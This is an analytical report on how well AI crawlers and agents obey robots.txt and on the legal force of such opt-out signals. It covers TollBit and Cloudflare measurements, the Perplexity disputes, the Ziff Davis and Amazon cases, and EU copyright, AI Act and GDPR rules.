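Assistants store copies of pages as well as robots.txt files, so some uses of an article may not appear in the site's log. TollBit's test pages displayed a code that changed every second, so the code in an answer showed when the assistant had last fetched the page. ChatGPT reused a copy for about 30 minutes, even for different users. Gemini kept a copy for each user for about 15 minutes. Claude still gave the original code when the test ended after 16 days.

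If twenty subscribers asked ChatGPT about the school budget within half an hour, the newspaper might therefore see only one visit. If the newspaper added a refusal the next day, an assistant with a long-lived copy of the article could keep answering from that copy without making a request that anyone could count as a violation.

### Whose bot was it?

Visitors can fake their names, so an analyst may blame the wrong company for a violation. In the controlled experiments, some of the apparent violations by otherwise well-behaved bots came from impostors.

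TollBit's first report lists "anthropic-ai" as an Anthropic bot and counts an average of 2.25 visits per page under that name. But Anthropic had told Longpre and colleagues that it didn't recognize the name. The visits could have come from old software or someone outside the company, and any violations among them would probably have counted against Anthropic.

TollBit also found the opposite problem, in which a real company's program used an undocumented name. Its network recorded about 45 million requests from a visitor identified only as "Google". Google's documentation didn't mention this name at the time, and the addresses weren't in its published ranges. But a reverse lookup led to Google, and the visits appeared when TollBit asked Gemini about a site. A publisher that relied on Google's lists could easily have dismissed the requests as fake.

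Many visitors give no bot name. In the last quarter of 2024, TollBit estimated an average of 1.89 million such "hidden" visits per site, nearly as many as the 2.06 million from AI bots that identified themselves. TollBit didn't establish how many of the hidden visits served AI products.

Agents that use ordinary browsers are even harder to count. Perplexity's browser, Comet, appears to load pages from the user's own computer when its agent is working, and it identifies itself as Chrome. In a newspaper's log, the agent would look like a subscriber at home. Other AI developers rent cloud browsers or pay a scraping company to collect pages, so the name and address in the log may be the supplier's.

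Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed the online collections of museums, libraries and archives after reports that swarms of bots were overloading their servers. Institutions found that robots.txt didn't keep the swarms away, and that some bots hid where they came from. These reports come from people dealing with overloaded sites, so they can't be used to estimate how often bots ignore robots.txt, but they include bots that a count of named bots would miss.

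Published compliance rates mostly describe bots that identify themselves, which probably makes bots as a whole look more obedient than they are. The rates also give companies an incentive to move their worst-behaved traffic to anonymous browsers, since doing so would improve their measured compliance.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of hiding some of its crawling. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity still reached their pages after they had refused its declared bots. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare alleged that Perplexity was fetching the pages through undeclared crawlers whose source kept changing.

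Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity obeys robots.txt by registering new domains that no search engine had indexed and disallowing all bots in their robots.txt files. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about their content.

Perplexity rejected the accusation. It said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. It also argued that its assistant fetches pages to answer users' questions, which it considers different from crawling.

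The first reply is a serious objection to Cloudflare's estimate of how much hidden traffic came from Perplexity, because a rented browser can serve many companies. It is less convincing against Cloudflare's test on new domains, because few others had a reason to visit them and Perplexity's answers contained their content.

The second reply doesn't really dispute that the visits took place. Cloudflare's staff were acting as users when they asked their questions, so Perplexity could say that its assistant did what they wanted. This raises the same disagreement about whether a refusal in robots.txt should stop user-triggered fetchers. But acting for a user doesn't justify hiding the fetcher's identity, because it can still give its own name.

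TollBit had raised a similar suspicion months earlier. On three sites in the second half of 2024, Perplexity sent more readers than PerplexityBot had made visits:

| Site | Visits by PerplexityBot | Readers sent by Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 937 | 7,203 |
| B | 545 | 10,382 |
| C | 577 | 1,920 |

TollBit thought unidentified bots were the most plausible explanation, but Perplexity could also have fetched a page once and linked to it in many answers. According to its help pages, Perplexity might still index the headline and a short summary of a blocked page, so a visitor arriving from Perplexity at a site that blocks it doesn't prove that Perplexity secretly visited the site. Cloudflare's test is stronger evidence because it used domains that nobody knew about.

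### Training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers

In the controlled experiments, SEO bots, which collect data for people who want their sites to rank higher in search results, complied with robots.txt most. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between.

The result for search engines is surprising, because Google promises that its common crawlers always obey robots.txt on automatic crawls. A category's average can be low even if some of its crawlers comply. Other bots may also pose as search crawlers, since few sites want to block Googlebot.

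AI training crawlers are difficult to observe because they work in bursts. TollBit saw especially heavy visits from GPTBot between late May and the end of June 2025, and it suspects that crawlers become active when a company needs data for a new model. A newspaper that ran a two-week study in a quiet period might record almost no visits from GPTBot and mistake that for obedience to a new rule.

User-triggered fetchers visit whenever people ask questions, so they produce a steadier record. They are also a growing part of the traffic. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, fetcher visits rose about 33 percent and AI search crawler visits rose about 59 percent, while training crawler visits fell about 15 percent, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping*.

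It isn't always clear which type a bot belongs to. TollBit's 2024 report classed OAI-SearchBot as a fetcher that gathers pages in real time, while OpenAI describes it as the crawler for ChatGPT's search features. The same report called ByteDance's Bytespider a training crawler, but press coverage of TollBit's 2026 data puts it among the page fetchers. Reclassifying one busy bot could change the compliance rates of both categories.

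Policies also differ by type of bot. OpenAI commits to keeping GPTBot off pages that a site disallows, but it currently makes no such commitment for ChatGPT-User. A single percentage for "AI bots" therefore combines fetches that break the operator's own commitment with fetches that only go against the site's wishes.

### TollBit's rising count

TollBit has the longest published series on AI bots' compliance with robots.txt, measured in bypasses, or requests for disallowed pages.

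| Quarter | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 12.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% |

TollBit counted 9,713,100 bypasses among 294,102,061 requests, or 3.3 percent, which corresponds to a compliance rate of 96.7 percent. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) later reported more than 26 million bypasses in March 2025 alone. Some of the increase comes from a larger network, since TollBit was adding publishers during this period.

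The percentages avoid that problem, but they can rise when more sites refuse an assistant, even if its behavior doesn't change. This is because they divide bypasses by all requests, including requests to sites that refuse nobody. If an assistant ignores robots.txt completely and visits 100 publishers equally often, 10 percent of its requests are bypasses when 10 publishers refuse it, and 30 percent when 30 do.

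New refusals may therefore have contributed to the rise. They probably weren't the main cause in early 2025 among publishers already in TollBit's network, because the company reports that most of them had refused the best-known bots before the year began. By June 2025, 73 percent of one group of TollBit sites refused GPTBot and 81 percent refused CCBot. But publishers that joined later could have brought new refusals, and sites were still adding rules for newer bots.

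The mix of bots changed too, but not enough to explain the jump from 13 to 30 percent. Even if AI search crawlers, the fastest-growing type, had made every bypass in the second quarter, the 59 percent increase in their visits would have raised the rate to at most about 21 percent, since TollBit found that total AI traffic grew. The rest of the rise must have come from more refusals, from bots obeying them less often, or from a different set of publishers.

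Slow updates can't explain much of the rise either, because a refusal from 2024 should have reached every crawler long before the end of 2025. The series is good evidence that AI bots go against publishers' refusals much more often than in 2024, but weaker evidence that any particular bot has become less obedient.

TollBit sells paywalls and campaigns for a law that would require automated visitors to identify themselves. Its counts could still be accurate, but nobody outside the company has its data, and its publishers signed up because they were concerned about AI traffic.

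### ChatGPT's fetcher and the European 15 percent

ChatGPT-User had the worst record in TollBit's data for the last quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that 42 percent of its requests reached content on sites that had explicitly refused it. OpenAI's documentation still applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User until December 9, almost ten weeks into that quarter. Unless most of the violations came in the last three weeks, either ChatGPT-User was reaching refused pages while that policy still applied, or impostors were using its name on a very large scale.

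This is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's test a few months earlier, in which ChatGPT-User obeyed the refusal. Cloudflare used a few domains it had set up for the test, and OpenAI may have changed the software afterwards. A program could also obey on one route through ChatGPT but not on another.

Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* gives a much higher compliance rate of 96.2 percent as of October 31, 2026. Both figures could be right. Known Agents finds that 15 percent of the top 1,000 websites refuse ChatGPT-User, and the share could be lower among the smaller sites that use Known Agents' analytics. If only about 4 percent of ChatGPT-User's visits to those sites went to pages that refuse it, it could ignore every refusal and still comply about 96 percent of the time. The same behavior would produce a much lower compliance rate on TollBit's publishers, where refusals are common.

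A more useful rate would compare a bot's visits to sites that refuse it with the visits it would have made without the refusal. Neither company publishes that comparison.

TollBit's data for the first half of 2026 became known mainly for a different number, 15 percent, which comes from its *State of the Bots* (2026) report, titled "The Bad Bots". On August 14, Search Engine Journal wrote that about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers on the European sites in the report reached addresses the sites had disallowed. PPC Land (2026) based its article on that account. By late September, a picture caption in Rijo's guide to robots.txt had shortened the finding to "15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored robots.txt".

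The caption is slightly misleading because the sites were European, while ChatGPT-User belongs to an American company and Bytespider to a Chinese one. Search Engine Journal's wording is also ambiguous. Read literally, its figure is a share of programs, such as three out of twenty, but it might instead combine results from many sites. Either way, TollBit's 2025 figure is a share of requests, so the drop from 30 to 15 percent doesn't mean that violations halved.

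ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (from the search company You.com) each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused them by name. More sites refused ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher, and it also reached disallowed pages on the most sites.

On the other half of the sites, ChatGPT-User may have obeyed, but it may also be that no user asked about those sites or that a network block stopped the request. A site counts as violated whether ChatGPT-User visited once or ten thousand times.

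PPC Land warns that a low number of violations by newer fetchers may mean only that site owners haven't heard of them, since a bot that few sites refuse has few chances to break a rule. Only 9 percent of the European sites refuse Claude-User, and 13 percent refuse Perplexity-User.

### Testing a clearer signal, a legal duty and a block

Researchers were able to compare the same intersections before and after a city switched off its red-light cameras. Almost no evidence of that quality exists for permission signals.

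The controlled robots.txt experiments come closest to testing the signal itself, because the researchers chose the rules. But varying how strict a rule is doesn't show whether a clearer rule works better. Testing that would require giving the same bots two files that disallow the same pages, for instance one that names each bot and one that relies on a wildcard group.

The four companies will start honoring the shared training token at different times, but the newspaper's log might not show any change when they do, because the token doesn't restrict crawling. Researchers would need to test the models themselves. They could publish invented facts on pages that allow training and on similar pages that prohibit it, then check later which facts a model has learned. The pages would have to be obscure, because a model could also learn the facts from copies on other sites.

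Explicit permission seems to correlate with more visits. In the second quarter of 2025, publishers with OpenAI licenses received 88 percent more visits per page from ChatGPT-User than publishers without them, up from a 10 percent difference the quarter before. But OpenAI probably sought licenses from publishers whose articles its users wanted, and those publishers might have received more visits even without a license.

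For the effect of law, the nearest thing to a cross-country comparison is TollBit's regional data from the same quarter:

| Region | Sites that refused GPTBot | AI requests per site, compared with US sites |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.5% | |
| Europe, including the UK | 45.8% | 27% fewer |
| Asia-Pacific | 13.5% | More than three times as many |

TollBit suggests that robots.txt is one reason for the difference between Asia-Pacific and American sites. This is plausible, since training crawlers were particularly active on the Asia-Pacific sites, where few owners had refused GPTBot. Europe doesn't fit this explanation, because its sites refused GPTBot less often than American ones but still received fewer requests.

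European law could be part of the reason, but so could the sites' language, size or subjects. The comparison also measures traffic, which can be low because nobody wants the pages. A proper test would compare how often the same bots violate the same rules on similar sites in Europe and the United States, or on European sites before and after a new legal duty took effect. The coverage of TollBit's 2026 report gives refusal rates for both continents but violation rates only for Europe. Browser privacy signals allow a better comparison, because one had legal backing and another didn't.

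Blocking stops some requests, but it may also lead some operators to look for other ways to collect pages. TollBit found that refusals and redirects by its customers' servers nearly quadrupled in the year to June 2025. The bypass rate it measured quadrupled over roughly the same period. TollBit says tighter controls led AI developers to use browsers that look like human visitors, and its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that AI companies can choose among dozens of scraping tools. If companies switch this way, visits from named bots would fall after a block even if the same companies were still collecting the pages.

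That claim comes from a company that sells bot controls, and the figures show only that two trends rose together. Growth in AI traffic could have caused both. The claim is still a good reason not to assume a block has worked because one bot's name disappears from the log.

A recent change at Cloudflare could provide a much better test. Since September 15, 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with ads on domains new to its network. Domains that joined in the weeks just before didn't get this default. Researchers could compare the two groups if Cloudflare shared the data, the sites were similar, and few owners had changed the setting. They would have to count unidentified visitors as well as named bots, because a rise in anonymous traffic on the blocked sites would suggest that some operators had hidden their bots' identities instead of staying away.

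## What legal force a signal has in the United States and Europe

In the United States, no federal statute requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, so a newspaper suing the operator of a crawler that requested disallowed pages would have to show that the operator broke some other law. In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal may turn otherwise legal copying into copyright infringement.

### "Keep off the grass"

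Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI for training models on its articles. Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied the articles even though the publisher's robots.txt files disallowed it.

One of the company's nine claims relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing technical protection for copyrighted works. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the publisher can't prove that it lost money. If 100,000 fetches each counted as one act, the minimum award would be $20 million.

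The law protects only a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a work. Such a measure, in its ordinary operation, requires anyone seeking access to apply information, a process or a treatment with the copyright holder's authority. A password qualifies because a visitor has to enter it to get in.

Stein (2025), a federal judge in New York, dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on December 15, 2025. Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Anyone can walk past the sign, and a crawler can fetch a disallowed page by ignoring the request.

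The claim also failed because Ziff Davis alleged only that OpenAI had disregarded its instructions, whereas circumvention means actively disabling a protection, for example by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer. Publishers would still face this problem even if a higher court decided that robots.txt does control access.

Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case in which a Pennsylvania court had treated robots.txt as a protective measure. In that case, a site's robots.txt did stop people from seeing its archived pages, because the software of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, enforced the file. The court warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general.

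An agent manifest might be closer to the 2007 case if browser software blocks the clicks it forbids, because removing that block would be more than ignoring a request. But the DMCA protects access to copyrighted works, so the law would be an odd way to enforce a shop's ban on new accounts.

Stein's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it left most of the lawsuit in place. OpenAI hadn't asked the court to dismiss the claims that its training and its models' answers infringed copyright. Ziff Davis can still argue that the copying was illegal, but not that OpenAI bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt.

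### Who visits Amazon when an agent shops there

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerned an agent that acts for a user, and Amazon had refused access much more directly than by a line in robots.txt. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity also declined to give the agent a user-agent name that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

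Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out what a company has to prove in a civil CFAA case. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information from it. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

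On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

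The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court vacated it on August 4. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

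The decision depended on how Comet works. Suppose a user asks its agent to find a kettle on Amazon:

1. The agent takes screenshots of what the user's browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers send back instructions, such as which link to open.
3. The browser on the user's own computer requests the page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court interpreted "whoever" to mean a person or company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user therefore accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. California's law defines access more broadly, but the claim under it failed for the same reason.

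Earlier cases supported different conclusions. The Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but the court had assumed without much analysis that the company accessed Facebook's servers. Another court had refused to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet did more than that extension, but like the extension, it had no direct contact with the other company's servers.

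The judges also worried that Amazon's broad reading of the CFAA could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one.

The court decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon, so it didn't have to decide whether Amazon's refusal had made any access unauthorized. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how much a site owner's refusal counts under the CFAA.

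Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), Amazon argued that site owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against the harm powerful agents could do. The court rejected the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the Ninth Circuit left open

The court said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result could be different for agents such as Google-Agent and Claude-Agent, which use browsers on their companies' servers. In that case the company's own computer contacts the site, and a court could treat that as access by the company.

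Ropes & Gray advises developers that an agent carries less risk under the CFAA if the user's device contacts the site. This gives developers an incentive to build the kind of agent that sites find hardest to recognize. An agent on a company's servers can be easier to identify, but its developer has less protection under the ruling.

It is also unclear how much independence an agent can have before its developer becomes responsible. Comet's agent needed both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. A court might find it harder to see the user as the visitor when a personal agent acts on an old instruction.

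If the user is the visitor, the user may also be the one who breaks the site's rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. In his view, site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but they tend to claim more than they need, and ordinary people can't check the terms of every site they visit.

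### Contract, trespass and copyright

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon soon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, on September 21. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Both actions relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

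People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's account holders have accepted its terms, so Amazon could close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. But few retailers would want to sue people for trying to buy something, and Meta or Perplexity could argue that it never agreed to the terms its users accepted.

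The newspaper would have more trouble with a contract claim, because a crawler that fetches an open page hasn't created an account or clicked "I agree". Robots.txt is even harder to present as a contract, since its standard describes the rules as requests.

A contract can still be enforced against a company that accepted it. hiQ, a data company, scraped profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping publicly available data wasn't access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended in December 2022 with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

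Ropes & Gray also mentions trespass to chattels, a claim against someone who interferes with another person's property, which for a website is the server. The owner generally needs to show some harm, such as a slower site or lost capacity, so one unwanted visit to the newspaper's site wouldn't be enough. A museum whose online collection went down because of heavy bot traffic would have a better case, but it would need to find out who ran the bots.

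Copyright law offers the newspaper more protection, because it applies to copying whether or not the site had a robots.txt file. If the newspaper registered its articles in time, a court can award up to $150,000 for each article that a company willfully infringed. Evidence that the company ignored the site's refusal might help prove willfulness. The company could argue that its copying was fair use, which requires no license.

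Copyright doesn't protect everything a site owner might care about. An assistant that reports the size of a school budget without copying the wording of the article it came from has used only a fact, which copyright doesn't cover. Copyright also doesn't help a shop that wants to stop agents from creating accounts, because creating an account doesn't involve copying the shop's content.

Publishers can't easily avoid these limits by suing under state law. Ziff Davis also claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by using Ziff Davis's articles. Stein dismissed that claim because federal copyright law already governs the unauthorized use of copyrighted works. An AI company could make the same objection to a contract claim that only forbade copying.

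### How the EU gives a refusal legal effect

EU law doesn't contain a simple command to obey robots.txt either. Its effect comes from a chain of rules:

1. Copying an article in order to analyze it normally requires the copyright holder's permission.
2. Article 4(1) of the 2019 Copyright Directive creates an exception for text and data mining, as long as the company has lawful access to the article.
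3. Article 4(3) removes that exception if the copyright holder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate way. For material online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example.
4. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include identifying and following these reservations.
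5. Measure 1.3 of the EU's Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, turns this duty into specific commitments for the companies that sign it.

Under the directive, whose wording W3C (2025) reproduces, the refusal is part of the test for whether copying is legal. In the United States, the newspaper's robots.txt would at most be evidence in a copyright case. In Europe, it can remove the exception that the AI company would otherwise rely on, in which case the company would need a license or another exception.

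Research organizations have a separate exception that applies even if the copyright holder has made a reservation. The newspaper could therefore refuse mining by an AI company but not by a university that qualifies for the exception.

Like the federal rules for road signs, the directive addresses governments, and national laws apply it to everyone else. The AI Act applies to companies directly. According to its preamble, a provider selling a model in the EU should follow the reservations wherever it trained the model. This matters because many large AI companies train their models in the United States.

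According to Open Future (2026), a European policy organization, signatories commit under Measure 1.3 to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, including later versions that are technically feasible. They also commit to following other machine-readable protocols that come from international or European standards work, or that have gained general agreement through an inclusive process at EU level.

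The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it commits to obeying robots.txt. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

It is less clear which newer signals the code covers. Kelley's shared training token is an ordinary robots.txt group, so the newspaper could argue that signatories must already follow it. A signatory could reply that the current standard uses these groups to name crawlers, not purposes. A Content-Usage header isn't part of robots.txt, so signatories would have to follow it only once it qualified under the second commitment.

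User-triggered fetchers are another gap. Measure 1.3 covers companies that scrape or otherwise compile data from the web, and an operator could argue that opening one page to answer one question is neither scraping nor compiling.

### What "machine-readable" means

Two German rulings on the same photograph show how much depends on this phrase. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes large collections of image links and captions that developers use to train AI models. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's site to check whether the caption matched the image. The agency's terms banned automated programs, but the ban was written in ordinary English.

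Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg and lost in September 2024. The regional court decided that the research exception covered LAION, so the agency's refusal made no difference. The court added, though it did not need to decide the point, that a refusal in ordinary language might well be machine-readable if current technology could understand it.

That remark could have large consequences, because the audit by Longpre and colleagues found restrictions on crawling or AI use far more often in sites' terms than in robots.txt. If ordinary terms count as machine-readable, site owners have refused AI training for much more of the web than robots.txt files indicate.

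Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a narrower view. It considered the technology available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, and found that Kneschke hadn't shown that software could then automatically recognize and act on a refusal written in prose. The general exception for text and data mining therefore protected LAION, as did the research exception. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

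The appeal ruling gives AI companies little help with what they copy today. A language model in 2026 can easily read a paragraph of website terms, so terms that didn't count as machine-readable in 2021 might count now. An operator could object that running a model over the terms of millions of sites costs much more than parsing a small text file. Terms of service also tend to contain vague conditions that lawyers disagree about.

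Robots.txt is a much safer choice, because programs have read it automatically since 1994. But neither ruling tested it. It also has a weakness, because it tells crawlers which pages not to visit, while the directive requires the copyright holder to reserve a use. If a newspaper's robots.txt disallows only GPTBot, that is a fairly clear refusal to OpenAI, but another company could argue that the newspaper hadn't refused its crawler.

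The reservation also has to come from the rightsholder, who is the freelancer in the case of the front-page photograph. The AI company might argue that the freelancer never refused anything, so the freelancer would be wise to authorize the newspaper's refusal in writing or embed a refusal in the photograph.

### The Commission's missing list

According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the formats that copyright holders can use to reserve their rights are fragmented. A company that wants to comply can't easily tell which ones it has to read.

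The European Commission wants to solve this with a list of accepted opt-out formats. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by the picture-industry association CEPIC, says the formats should be technically feasible and broadly accepted. The Commission's consultation on the formats closed on January 23, 2026, two weeks later than first planned, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*.

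According to the law firm CMS, the Commission will next bring the different groups together to seek general agreement. It will then publish the list of formats and review it at least every two years. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* adds that the Commission expects both signatories and other providers under the AI Act to respect the listed formats.

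No published version of the list is known. Until one appears, the second commitment in Measure 1.3 has less practical effect than the first. The newspaper can add a TDMRep file, but it can't point to an official list that obliges a company to look for that file.

The list could also favor formats that are already popular. Project DISCO, which presents a technology-industry view, says Article 4 is deliberately broad to avoid picking winners, but a list would have to choose some formats over others. If the Commission includes the shared training token, the four companies that chose it will have influenced which signals the rest of the industry must obey. If it leaves the token out, site owners may have to publish one signal for those companies and another to satisfy the regulator.

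### Robots.txt and personal data

EU data protection law gives robots.txt a different role. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a crawler collects information about identifiable people, such as the name of a teacher quoted in the budget story, no matter who holds the copyright.

The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain how this would work. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the draft on July 7, 2026, and took comments until October 30, so the final version may differ.

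A company needs a legal basis to collect personal data. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The company must have a legitimate interest, the data must be necessary for it, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

Under the draft, companies should exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, because the GDPR requires them to collect no more personal data than they need. Robots.txt also affects the third condition, the balancing test, which considers what people could reasonably expect.

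In one of the board's examples, a person who posts on an open platform can reasonably expect AI developers to collect the post, because the platform doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. In the other, users can't reasonably expect their posts to be collected, because the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs to prohibit scraping and states that it doesn't allow AI training on their data.

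Ignoring a robots.txt file therefore counts against a company, but it doesn't automatically make the scraping illegal. RFC 9309 allows a crawler to fetch anything on a site that has no robots.txt file, but the board warns that a missing file doesn't amount to consent under the GDPR.

The data protection board's draft groups robots.txt with CAPTCHAs as a technical measure, whereas Stein compared it to a sign on a lawn. The two positions are compatible because Stein had to decide whether the file could keep a crawler out, while the board was interested in what the people whose data was on the site could learn from it.

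The draft also makes it harder for an AI company to avoid responsibility by using a supplier. A company that hires a scraper and tells it what to collect will generally be responsible for the collection. If the company reuses someone else's existing dataset, it and the dataset's maker are in principle each responsible for their own part. This goes further than the four companies' promises about the shared training token.

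### Who can enforce these rules

A duty to follow a signal has little effect if nobody acts when a company ignores it. Each law gives that power to different people:

| Route | Who can act | What they can seek | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-circumvention law | Copyright holder | Damages, injunction | Ziff Davis's claim failed |
| US anti-hacking law | Site owner with $5,000 in losses | Damages, injunction | Amazon won an injunction, then lost it |
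| US contract law | Site owner, against whoever accepted its terms | Damages, injunction | hiQ agreed to $500,000 and an injunction |
| US trespass law | Server owner who can show harm | Damages, injunction | Undecided for AI agents |
| US copyright law | Copyright holder | Damages, injunction | The December 2025 ruling left Ziff Davis's main claims standing |
| EU copyright law | Copyright holder, in a national court | Damages, injunction | Kneschke lost twice |
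| AI Act | European Commission | Fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since August 2, 2026 |
| GDPR | National authorities, or the people affected | Fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders; compensation | The guidance on robots.txt is still a draft |

The Code of Practice sets no fines of its own. To take action against a signatory that ignores robots.txt, the Commission would have to use the AI Act.

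None of the court cases in the table produced a penalty for ignoring robots.txt itself. hiQ's payment comes closest, but it was for breaking an agreement.

Penalties under the GDPR are harder to count because a regulator would fine a company for collecting too much data or having no legal basis, not for "ignoring robots.txt." One French case came close to penalizing an ignored signal, though it concerned users' own privacy settings rather than a website's message to crawlers. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined Kaspr €240,000, partly for collecting the contact details of LinkedIn users who had chosen to limit who could see them.

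The AI Act's copyright duty began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching it. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The lack of a well-known fine by late 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

European law imposes the stronger duty, but enforcement also depends on somebody finding the violation and thinking it worth pursuing. The newspaper can sue for infringement of its own copyright, but it can't fine a company under the AI Act. It can only complain and hope the Commission acts. Kneschke's case over one photograph took years, far longer than a traffic ticket, and he lost.

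### One ignored rule in both systems

Suppose the newspaper's robots.txt contains this rule for ExampleBot, an invented training crawler that belongs to an American AI company:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

ExampleBot fetches the story on the school budget anyway, and the company trains a model on it. The story has no paywall, and it quotes a teacher by name.

If the newspaper is in California, an anti-circumvention claim would probably fail for the reasons Stein gave, since the crawler didn't break through any barrier to reach the page. On a CFAA claim, the newspaper could overcome the issue on which Amazon lost, because the company's own servers made the request. But anyone could read the page, so under the hiQ ruling the visit wasn't unauthorized. One fetch would also cause far less than the $5,000 in losses the claim requires.

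The company never accepted the newspaper's terms, and its single visit didn't harm the newspaper's server, so the newspaper can't rely on contract or trespass either. Its remaining claim is copyright infringement over the copy, and the company will probably argue fair use. The robots.txt rule may help show that the company acted willfully, but the newspaper could have brought the same claim without it.

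If the newspaper is in Hamburg, the company would want to rely on the exception for text and data mining. The newspaper would reply that it had reserved its rights in a machine-readable file addressed to the company's crawler. If the court agreed, the exception would not apply and the copy would infringe copyright, unless the company had a license or another exception applied. The server log would be useful evidence because it shows that the company obtained a copy.

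The company's best defense may be to argue that German copyright law covers only copying in Germany and that it made its copies on servers in Virginia. The AI Act is meant to close this gap by imposing a copyright duty on the company if it sells its model in the EU, but only the Commission can fine it for breaching that duty. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, the Commission could also cite the company's promise to follow robots.txt.

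If the GDPR applies to the company, the teacher can separately complain to the data protection authority, whichever server the company used. Under the draft guidelines, the authority would count the ignored rule against the company when weighing the company's interests against the teacher's. It could fine the company or order it to delete the data, but the newspaper wouldn't receive any of the fine.

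## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control: a signal without legal backing and one with it

When the newspaper's subscriber opens the story on the school budget, the page may load advertising companies' code that records the visit. The subscriber can object through two browser signals. Do Not Track (DNT), which browsers began to offer in 2011, is a request to companies not to track the person. Global Privacy Control (GPC), which its designers announced in 2020, is an instruction to a site not to sell or share the person's data.

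Each is a single line that the browser adds to its requests:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

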